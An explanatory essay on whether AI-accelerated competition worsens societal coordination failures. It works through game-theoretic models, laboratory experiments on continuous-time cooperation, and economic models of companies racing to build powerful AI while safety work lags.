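# Does AI worsen society's coordination failures by speeding up competition?

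## What is the societal alignment problem, and what would make it worse?

The societal alignment problem is the failure of a society's competitive systems (its markets, states and institutions) to produce what their members want, even though each member acts sensibly. The problem is much older than AI. For example, fishing fleets overfish a sea they all need, and rival countries buy weapons that leave none of them safer. AI can speed up competition among traders, employers, armies and the companies that build AI, but people disagree about whether the extra speed makes the problem worse.

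When families bid for houses near a good school, one family may send a second parent out to work so it can outbid its neighbours. The neighbours then do the same. Prices rise, and the same families end up in the same houses, with less time at home and less money in reserve. A family that kept one parent at home would lose its house, and no family can make the others stop.

### Two games that look alike

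The standard model for such cases is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Two parties each choose to cooperate or to cheat. Here, the parties are two AI companies that have agreed to develop AI no faster than safety work advances. Cooperating means keeping that agreement (pacing), and cheating means developing at full speed (racing). The table gives each company's payoff in points, with company A's first.

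| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. A gets more by cheating in either case, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual cheating is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither party can gain by switching alone. Trust does not help, because A would still do better by cheating even if it knew for certain that B would cooperate.

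Suppose cheating alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers distrust a product that one company rushed out while its rival took care. A now prefers to cooperate if B cooperates (3 against 2) and to cheat only if B cheats (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and each party would stop racing if it were sure that the other would. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and cheating is worth 1 + p, so A cooperates whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is also worth 3p but cheating is worth 1 + 4p, so cheating is better at every value of p.

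The two games call for different remedies. In a coordination game, credible assurance is enough, and an inspection or a public commitment might supply it. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of later retaliation. The two games are hard to tell apart from outside. An executive who says "we would slow down if our rivals did" could be playing either, since players in both games prefer 3 points each to 1 point each. The difference is whether the executive would race ahead once the rivals had slowed, and an executive who would do so has good reason to keep quiet about it.

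### Where the idea comes from

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the assumption that groups act on their members' shared interests. He argued that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why. If the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's payment will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can enjoy it without paying. An earlier edition of the entry identifies this structure as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

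Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, but the label overstates what he argued. Olson made an exception for small groups, where he expected some voluntary contribution, though less than would be best for the group, with the largest members contributing more than their share. This exception could matter for AI because few companies can afford to train the most capable systems.

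Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal takes the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. If the animal brings its owner 1 and does damage of 2, shared equally among ten herdsmen, the owner bears 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the village as a whole loses 1. Every herdsman has the same incentive to add animals, so together they ruin the pasture. In a later restatement, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin wrote that people without scruples first gain an advantage over those who hold back, and that some of those who held back then see they are losing and give up their restraint. He also limited the claim to an "unmanaged" commons, so it does not apply where users manage theirs.

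AI researchers often call such traps "Moloch", after a god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the usage to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" of 30 July 2014, which took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". The families bidding for houses are among Alexander's examples. In his account, competitors pursuing one goal get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the others copy them or fail. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander listed four things that limit such contests: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that firms and politicians win partly by giving people what they want. He expected technology to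 weaken most of these, and doubted that coordination would improve enough to compensate.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumed wholly selfish people, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. Suppose company A gives company B's points a twentieth of the weight of its own. If A gains 2 points by cheating on a cooperative B, and B loses 3, A counts that loss as 0.15 and still cheats. This much concern for others changes a decision only when the harm to them is more than twenty times the private gain. Some pollution probably does that much harm, and a technology that risked a catastrophe easily would, but much ordinary commercial rivalry would not.

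Liv Boeree, who applied the idea to AI companies in a TED talk, called for leaders willing to refuse the Moloch game. A researcher in AI alignment and game theory replied in a comment, offered as a personal guess, that willingness might achieve nothing if such leaders lost their jobs. On this view, how much leaders lose by showing restraint matters more than their willingness to show it. The table supports the comment, because a new chief executive with the same payoffs would face the same choice.

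### How it differs from aligning an AI system

The phrase "societal alignment problem" has no settled origin. The closest published term is the "social alignment problem" in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which distinguishes direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is driving political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned.

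Korinek and Balwit's term still describes an AI system, whereas the societal alignment problem describes competition among people and organisations and would exist without AI. Solving direct alignment would not solve it. If a perfectly obedient AI ran each company in the prisoner's dilemma, each AI would cheat to maximise its owner's points, and both owners would end with 1. Similarly, a board that tells an automated chief executive to keep pace with rivals may get what it asked for, including compromises it regrets, because the other boards gave the same order. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that alignment does not compose, meaning that individually aligned systems can still form harmful collectives.

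Other writers use similar terms for related ideas. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that an economy that pursues endless growth will produce AI that does the same unless people reform the economy first. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over institutions that stop needing them, calls for research into "ecosystem alignment" across a whole civilisation with human and artificial parts. A forum post, *The Alignment Problem No One Is Talking About*, counts people as misaligned whenever they compete for the same finite resource. That is broader than the sense used here, which covers cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where the players miss an outcome they would both prefer. The post's definition also includes pure contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss and no such outcome exists.

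*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that humanity has no coherent set of shared interests for AI to be aligned with. If that is right, any definition that mentions what the members of a society want is also in doubt. Korinek and Balwit concede much of this, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns individual preferences into a complete and rational ranking for society. But the societal alignment problem only requires agreement on some rankings, which people can reach even if they cannot agree on how to rank everything. Both companies, for example, prefer 3 points each to 1 point each, whatever else they disagree about.

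Competition is often good for people, so more of it is not by itself a failure. Two grocers who agree to keep prices high are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, and if both do so, both earn less but their customers pay less. Korinek and Balwit likewise say that society lets companies hurt one another by competing as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether the players are in a healthy market or an arms race, because it leaves out everyone except the two of them.

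### Three meanings of "AI speeds up the race"

A *uniform speed-up* makes every process faster by the same factor, including safety work, detecting cheating and responding to it. Suppose AI companies release a new model every twelve months, after a three-month safety review. With a fourfold uniform speed-up, they release one every three months, after a review of about three weeks. The review still takes up a quarter of the cycle.

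In an *uneven speed-up*, competitive moves get faster, but safety work, detection or response speeds up less or not at all. For example, if releases speed up to one every three months but a safety review still takes three months, a careful company would spend the whole cycle reviewing, while a careless one would use that time to get ahead.

People also say that AI speeds up the race when they mean that the prize for being ahead has grown, for instance because the leader might win lasting economic or military dominance. A larger prize changes the payoffs, not how fast competitors move. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the reward for cheating alone from 5 to 9 increases the gain from breaking an agreement from 2 points to 6. The effect on the coordination game can be more drastic. Increasing the reward for cheating alone from 2 to 4 makes it exceed the 3 points for cooperating, so the game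 becomes a prisoner's dilemma and assurance stops working. A larger prize and faster moves may well arrive together, but evidence that one has occurred doesn't show that the other has.

### Four tests of "worse"

Competition can get worse in at least four ways:

1. Restraint stops being an equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma it never was one, but parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain it, and a change might take that away.
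2. Racing does more harm. Mutual cheating, worth 1 point each in the table, comes to be worth less.
3. Less time remains to repair a mistake before it is permanent.
4. More of the cost falls on people outside the race, who have no row or column in the table.

A change can pass one test but fail another. Suppose that when both companies race, each gets −10 instead of 1. Racing now does far more harm, but a company whose rival races is better off holding back and getting 0 than racing and getting −10. Greater danger can therefore lead at least one company to hold back.

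Faster competition may worsen coordination failures because AI speeds up competition more than it speeds up the institutions and tests that catch mistakes. Legislatures and courts deliberate at a human pace, and some safety tests need months of use to reveal a fault. If products, trades and attacks come faster, a mistake spreads further before anyone can respond. Korinek and Balwit observe that AI systems can already have effects almost instantly and anywhere in the world, and that misalignment matters more as people delegate more often, at higher stakes and with less oversight. Speed can also force competitors to act faster still. An army whose opponent decides in seconds cannot wait for a general, so it hands the decision to a machine, and its opponent must then do the same. Those who show restraint find out sooner that they are losing, and on Hardin's account some of them then abandon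 it. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* attributes the danger to the same process, the runaway growth of short-term incentives and competitive pressure on a global scale.

The case against this view is that payoffs drive these outcomes, and speed need not change the payoffs. A company still gains 2 points by cheating on a cooperative partner, whether the game lasts a year or a second. If AI also speeds up monitoring and retaliation, a cheat keeps its advantage for less time, and agreements may become easier to keep. Technology also helps people find one another and organise, as Alexander granted. The leading AI developers may be few enough to count as one of the small groups that Olson exempted from his conclusion that self-interested people will not act in their common interest. Faster competition also brings its benefits sooner, including safer products where customers will pay for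 safety.

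## If every move comes faster, is cooperation harder to sustain?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both parties cheat no matter how quickly they choose. When they deal with each other for years, a party tempted to cheat must weigh what it would gain before the other responds against what it would lose afterwards. If every process speeds up equally, the response also comes sooner, so cooperation should be no harder to sustain than before, and may be easier.

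### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose the payoffs in the earlier table are points per year instead of per choice: R = 3 for mutual restraint, T = 5 for cheating alone and P = 1 for mutual cheating. Each company threatens to cheat forever if the other ever cheats. The threat is believable because a company whose rival will always cheat gets 1 point a year by cheating too and 0 by holding back.

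Both companies also value later points less than present ones. At a discount rate of r, a point due in t years is worth e^(−rt) points today, so at 10% a year a point due in one year is worth about 0.90. Cooperating for ever is worth R/r, or 30 points. A company that cheats earns T until its rival replies, after the response time L, and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − e^(−rL)) + P e^(−rL)] / r.

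Cooperating is worth at least as much when

e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The left side is the share of a company's total concern that it gives to the time after the reply. The right side is the yearly gain from unanswered cheating (T − R) divided by the sum of that gain and the yearly loss once retaliation starts (R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side of the condition is one half, so at a discount rate of 10% a year the condition holds for response times up to about 6.9 years. If the rival takes ten years to reply, cheating is worth 35.3 points against 30 for cooperating, and the agreement fails. Cutting the response time to one year lowers the value of cheating to 13.8 points, so the agreement holds.

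This condition depends on the response time, weighted by how impatient the parties are, and not on how many models a company releases each year. Impatience includes the chance that the rivalry ends through a bankruptcy or a takeover, since a company that expects to be gone next year has little to fear from retaliation if it cheats. Suppose that chance adds 10% a year to the companies' own 10% discount rate, for a total of 20%, and a reply takes four years. The agreement fails, because the longest response time it can survive is now about 3.5 years. Now suppose that replies and endings both come four times as fast, while the companies' own discount rate stays the same. Replies take one year, and the chance of an ending rises to 40% a year, for a total of 50%. The longest response time the agreement can survive falls to about 1.4 years, but the actual response time has fallen further, so the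 agreement holds. If the companies' own discount rate had also quadrupled, the agreement would still fail.

A bigger temptation to cheat makes agreements more fragile. If the payoff from cheating while the other side cooperates rises from 5 to 9, the longest response time that still sustains cooperation falls from 6.9 years to 2.9, at a 10% discount rate. But a fast enough response can offset any finite temptation, because the right side of the condition is always below 1 and the left side approaches 1 as the response time shrinks.

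All this shows only that cooperation is possible. If each company expects the other to cheat from the start, mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. More generally, the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for every two-player game with discounting, implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation, but also a wide range of worse outcomes. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reach the cooperative equilibrium.

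### What people do when they can reply at once

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had undergraduates play the prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs, changing partners after each 60-second game. In the main version, players could switch between cooperating and cheating whenever they liked, saw each other's switches almost instantly, and earned points continuously. In a second version, the 60 seconds were divided into eight turns, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each turn. In a third, they made one choice that counted. The game's length and the points at stake were the same in all three, so only the speed of reply varied. If both players cooperated for the full minute, they earned 10 points each, while a lone cooperator earned 0. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, after twelve practice games.

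| Payoff for cheating alone / both cheating | Continuous | Eight turns | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

Payoffs mattered a lot with eight turns and very little in continuous play, as one would expect from the condition above when the response time is close to zero. The typical player responded to cheating in 0.62 seconds, so a player who cheated early in the game nearly always gained less than a cent. Retaliation was also not permanent in practice. When a player cheated with more than ten seconds left, the cheater was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases.

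Friedman and Oprea then derived a formula for how much cooperation to expect. If τ is the response time as a fraction of the whole game, the predicted share of time in cooperation is 1 − √2·Tτ/(R − P), or zero if that is negative. They tested it in new sessions with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 turns per minute. Cooperation never became established with two or four turns, rose almost linearly as the response time shrank, and came close to the level in continuous play with one-second turns. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions that they say they could not fully justify, and other equilibria exist, but it predicted results they had not yet collected. A uniform speed-up doesn't change the prediction, because halving both the response time and the length of the game leaves τ the same.

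In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues ran games of 20 and 60 seconds at the University of Bologna, some with a fixed ending and some that could stop at any moment. Players could switch about six times a second. Mutual cooperation paid 1 point a second, cheating a cooperating partner paid 2, and mutual cheating paid nothing. Players took between 1.4 and 1.75 seconds on average to reply to a cheating partner in every version, so the short games resemble a small, uneven speed-up in which the game ends sooner but people reply no faster.

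| | Fixed ending, median | Random ending, median |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (on average, if random) | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| 20 seconds (on average, if random) | 79.2% | 47.0% |

The figures are the share of time a player spent cooperating, over all 23 games of a session. Shortening the game reduced cooperation slightly when the ending was fixed and a great deal when it was random. The repeated-game condition does not explain the larger drop. A one-in-twenty chance per second that the game stops works like a discount rate of 5% a second, at which cooperation should survive response times of almost 14 seconds, and the players responded in under two.

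Bigoni and colleagues think random endings make it harder to learn which strategy works best, because some games end so soon that cheating goes unpunished. By their calculation, a player who always cheated against someone who retaliated could expect 0.48 points a second in the short random games, compared with 0.06 in the long fixed ones. Cooperating still earned more if the partner was willing, but players took longer to discover this. When the researchers announced the lengths of the same games in advance, average cooperation rose from 52% to 57%, still short of the 63% in games that always lasted 20 seconds. I would not read too much into the exact numbers, but the pattern suggests that people can fail to settle on cooperation even when replies are quick enough to support it, especially if they cannot tell how long the contest will last.

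Both experiments also differ greatly from competition between companies. They involved two players, small sums and moves that a player could undo in under a second. The effect may be weaker with more players, since a four-person experiment that Bigoni and colleagues cite found that continuous play helped somewhat less. Rivals may also cooperate at their customers' expense, like the two grocers who keep prices high. Friedman and Oprea describe a computer system that, from the early 1990s, let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch each other's. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep prices high, costing customers up to $2 billion.

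### When rivals see each other only through noise

The players in both experiments saw every move their partner made. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) examines what happens when players can't see every move. It compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of information. With perfect observation, all three changes are equivalent and help cooperation. With imperfect observation, a lower interest rate still helps, but if the rate is already low, shorter periods and faster reporting both make cooperation harder.

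The reason is false alarms. Suppose two AI companies have promised to limit their training runs but cannot see each other's. Each watches the price of renting AI chips, which rises if either company trains more than it promised but also moves for other reasons. Over a full year, cheating would raise the average price by three times its usual random variation (three standard deviations), which is easy to spot. A monthly average is about 3.5 times as noisy, so cheating would raise it by less than one standard deviation, and in a daily price the effect would be almost impossible to detect.

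Now suppose that cheating for a year is unprofitable only if it raises the chance of retaliation by 50 percentage points. Cheating for a month brings a twelfth of the gain, so about 4 points are enough to deter it. The companies set a price above which they retaliate, just strict enough to deter cheating over one period. If the random movements are independent and follow a bell curve, two honest companies face these odds:

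| How often they check and can react | Chance per year that a false alarm starts a race |
|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.1% |
| Monthly | 6% |
| Daily | 55% |

Checking more often reduces what a cheat can gain before the next check, but each check then draws on less information, which makes cheating harder to tell from honest behaviour. At short intervals, the second effect is larger. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves an extreme case of this for two firms that choose how much to produce and see only a noisy market price. As the time between their decisions approaches zero, false alarms eliminate every gain from cooperating, even if the firms can make side payments. The best interval is long enough to gather information but short enough that a cheat cannot profit for long.

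An agreement to react only to the yearly average price works only if the companies are unable to react sooner. If they check prices daily, they also have to resist acting on what they see during the year. After six months of reassuring prices, each company knows it can cheat without pulling the average low enough to trigger a reaction. After six bad months, each would want to cut output to avoid a race, but because each expects the other to make part of the cut, both produce too much from the start.

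Cartels have run into this problem. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to hold a target price, but failed and could not tell who was overproducing. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's proof assumes that information arrives continuously and reveals only total output, not each company's. They point out that neither assumption held under this arrangement.

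Whether cooperation survives very fast play also depends on the kind of news players receive. In the model of Abreu and colleagues, some cooperation can survive if cheating produces occasional sudden bad news, as when an inspector finds an undeclared data centre, because honest parties rarely produce such news. It cannot survive if the only signals are occasional good news, because the absence of good news over a short interval is almost no evidence of cheating. A laboratory test is consistent with the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo gave players noisy price information, varied how long they had to wait before changing their output, and found that quick replies no longer helped them collude.

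So the claim that a uniform speed-up is harmless or helpful holds if evidence about a rival also accumulates faster, say because four times as many inspections take place each year. The companies then have as much to go on at each decision as before. But if only decisions and reports come faster, while the evidence builds up at the old rate, more speed can ruin an agreement that was working.

### When someone can win

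A player can retaliate against cheating only if another round follows. John Nash noticed that a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round has only one equilibrium outcome, in which both players cheat throughout. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat then. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, neither can be punished for cheating in the round before, so both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

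People rarely follow this reasoning to its conclusion. In ten-round games, experienced players typically cooperate at first, begin to cheat around the fifth round and seldom cooperate after the eighth. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, the median pair cooperated until the last few seconds. Quick replies explain the difference. With payoffs of 18 and 4, a player who is still cooperating when the other cheats loses at most 0.12 points out of about 10, because they can reply within a hundredth of the game. A player who cheats a quarter of the game too early loses about 1.4 points. In the Bologna games with a fixed ending, players learned to wait longer before cheating. In the 60-second version, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before the end in the last five.

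Two ferry companies on the English Channel may offer a parallel outside the laboratory. They raised their prices substantially once the Channel Tunnel was certain to take much of their market. If a known ending destroyed cooperation, we would expect a price war. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the ending did not matter because the companies could respond to each other quickly enough. The economist who documented the case instead attributed the increase to the companies having less reason to fear the regulator.

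However, neither the ferries nor the students were competing for a prize that went to whoever was ahead at the end. Cheating for the last three seconds of Friedman and Oprea's game was worth two cents at most. In a race for a decisive lead, most of the value comes at the end, so players who ignore two cents may well be tempted to cheat.

A large enough prize can make cheating the better choice in the earlier example. With a response time of one year, cheating was worth 13.8 points and cooperating 30. Suppose there is some chance that a year's head start becomes permanent, so that the cheater earns 5 points a year forever despite any retaliation. Cheating is then the better choice if that chance is above 45%. If a permanent lead is worth 9 points a year, a chance of 22% is enough. Even a company that would prefer both to hold back might then race, because it fears that its rival has made the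 same calculation.

Speeding up every move equally doesn't change the odds that others can respond to a cheat in time. Suppose a cheat needs three years to win a race and the others need one year to respond. If both happen four times faster, the cheat needs nine months and the others need three, so the response still comes a third of the way through. But if only the race speeds up, the cheat wins after nine months, three months before the others respond.

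## What happens when AI capabilities speed up and safety work does not?

In the games so far, a company that raced cost its rival money. A race to build powerful AI could also end in a disaster that ruins everyone, including the winner, and this becomes more likely if capabilities improve faster than safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's caution. Suppose there are two teams, each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Each team then chooses a caution of μ/2, so if μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 50%.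 With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams that know each other's skill, it is 67%, because a close rival pushes the leader to be less cautious.

Each team in the model chooses its level of caution only once, so the model doesn't represent the pace of development. It can still represent the effect of an uneven speed-up. When capabilities speed up and safety work does not, a safety review takes up more of each release cycle, so caution sets a team back further. An advantage in skill then makes up for less of that setback, which the model represents as a lower μ. Halving μ to 0.5 raises the risk with two uninformed teams from 50% to 75%.

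### Capabilities against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to a top speed of 1. A company's capability is the sum of its development so far. Safety work determines how much capability is safe, and this threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1 and does not depend on what the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because the existing AI stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

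Development itself costs nothing in the model. A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance at the same pace.

They then compare racing at all times with pacing. Companies that pace develop at speed g when they are level at the threshold, so they never exceed it. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far to go before waiting.

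Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the companies slow down together from 1 to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth and both avoid the hazard. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down. These two costs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
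| Between the two costs | Racing or pacing | Both would rather slow down together, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | A leading company gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

When the hazard is low, companies cannot sustain an agreement to pace forever. A company that races from the threshold is guaranteed at least what it would earn if both raced, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would earn by pacing. The table covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two companies and the threshold. If companies can also react to the whole history of the race, permanent pacing still fails at low hazards, but Fudenberg and Koh can rule out every compromise between pacing and racing only under a further condition on impatience.

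At intermediate hazards, the companies face something like the coordination game from the first section. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Pacing can last if each company would respond to a breach by racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead is exactly at the threshold. If the company paces until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the company earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to make the company race if it expects its rival to race.

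All this assumes that each company sees the other's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide what they have built until they deploy it.

### Doubling the speed of capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1. Replacing it with a variable k, which they do not do, shows the effect of an uneven speed-up. With a constant hazard λ and a discount rate r, two level companies that pace can expect profits worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their present rate. If both race, their profits grow faster but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so the multiple becomes 1/(r + λ − k(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (k − g)(α − β). By the same reasoning, a company gains by slowing down alone when λ > (k − g)α.

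This example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and λ = 0.9, with one unit of time equal to ten years. The companies discount the future at 30% a year, and racing above the threshold creates a disaster hazard of about 9% a year, or a 59% chance of disaster within a decade. The next table shows what happens when different parts of the race run twice as fast.

| What doubles | Top speed | Safety speed | Hazard | Cutoffs | What can last |
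|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Capabilities | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 and 3 | Racing only |
| Capabilities and safety work | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 and 2 | Racing only |
| Capabilities and hazard | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 and 3 | Racing or pacing |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 and 2 | Racing or pacing |

If only capabilities speed up, pacing stops being an equilibrium. If safety work and the hazard double too, pacing is an equilibrium again, which agrees with the earlier finding that a uniform speed-up doesn't make cooperation harder.

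If racing brings twice the growth each year while the yearly hazard stays the same, doubling the speed of safety work is not enough, because racing then offers more growth for the same danger. Whether the hazard would also double depends on its source. If every new model carries a fixed chance of disaster, building twice as many models a year will double the hazard. If the hazard comes from criminals who would misuse any sufficiently capable system, and their number stays the same, it may hardly change.

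When capabilities alone double, the value of joint racing rises from 0.34 to 0.53 times a unit of starting profit, while pacing stays at 0.40. Both companies now prefer to race, so the race is no longer a coordination failure between them. The chance of disaster within ten years is still 59%, and everyone outside the companies still bears that risk. The conflict is now between the companies and the public, so assurances between the companies would not resolve it.

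This result depends on the hazard being constant above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a hazard that grows in proportion to the gap. To compare it with their cutoffs, they calculate an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. With their slope of about 6.41, the effective hazard at a top speed of 1 is again 0.9. At a top speed of 2, companies reach high hazards sooner, and the effective hazard rises to about 2.14. This lies between the cutoffs of 1.5 and 3, so pacing can still last. But the effective hazard is now only 43% above the lower cutoff, compared with 80% before the speed-up. If it had started only 10% above, the speed-up would have left racing as the only possibility.

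So an uneven speed-up need not destroy an agreement to pace. It is most likely to destroy one that was already fragile, or to do so when the danger depends little on how far capabilities have outrun safety. Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to illustrate the regions, not to estimate the danger from real AI systems, so we cannot use their model to determine which case we are in.

Speeding up capabilities but not safety work can also leave companies less time to turn back. Suppose two level companies have already raced past the threshold and are considering stopping until safety work catches up. While they wait, they bear the hazard but their profits don't grow. With the starting numbers and a constant hazard, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work can catch up within about 15 months. Companies that race from the threshold get that far ahead of safety work in 15 months. If their top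 speed is 30% higher, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work can catch up within three and a half months, and they pass that point after about two months of racing. At this higher speed, pacing is still an equilibrium for companies that begin on the threshold, but companies that have raced for three months would both rather continue.

### Why more danger can mean more restraint

A higher hazard favours pacing in this model because a disaster ends the profits of the company that caused it. If the hazard in the starting example rises from 0.9 to 1.1, a leading company will slow down even if it expects its rival to race forever. Spending time at the threshold lets the rival narrow the gap, but the added safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it loses. Companies therefore keep racing only when they find the hazard tolerable.

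But a danger can only restrain a company that expects to suffer from it. Suppose the true hazard is 1.1 but both companies believe it is 0.4. Both then prefer to race, and pacing cannot last. The same happens if the disaster would hurt the public badly but leave the companies' profits mostly intact. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also considered the harm to society. Liability law could have this effect if courts could make companies pay for the damage, though a company bankrupted by the disaster would pay only what it has.

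Faster safety work also helps, because it reduces the growth that a company gives up by pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard grows with the gap, the same improvement is not quite enough. Better safety work keeps a racing company closer to the threshold, which makes racing safer too, so the effective hazard drops to 0.77, just below the upper cutoff of 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh show that on balance faster safety work never makes pacing harder to sustain. However, if the hazard rises slowly enough with the gap, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as the companies can.

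The model also leaves out the companies' choice of how much safety work to do, so its threshold rises at the same speed no matter how much they spend on safety.

### More companies and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

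When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda's explanation, in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, is that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30, and otherwise the winner gains 10. Winning is worth 7 − 9 = −2 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is certain to build it, a firm that stays out expects to lose 9. If the firm enters the race with an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe stays the same, it expects to lose 5.5.

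In this simplified version, the firm would stay out if its rival did, so an assurance that the rival would stay out could stop the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a firm can convincingly promise to put more into safety, its rivals have a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading company doesn't get this benefit when its rival races regardless. Whether one careful company changes anything depends on how its rivals respond, and economic models can support either answer.

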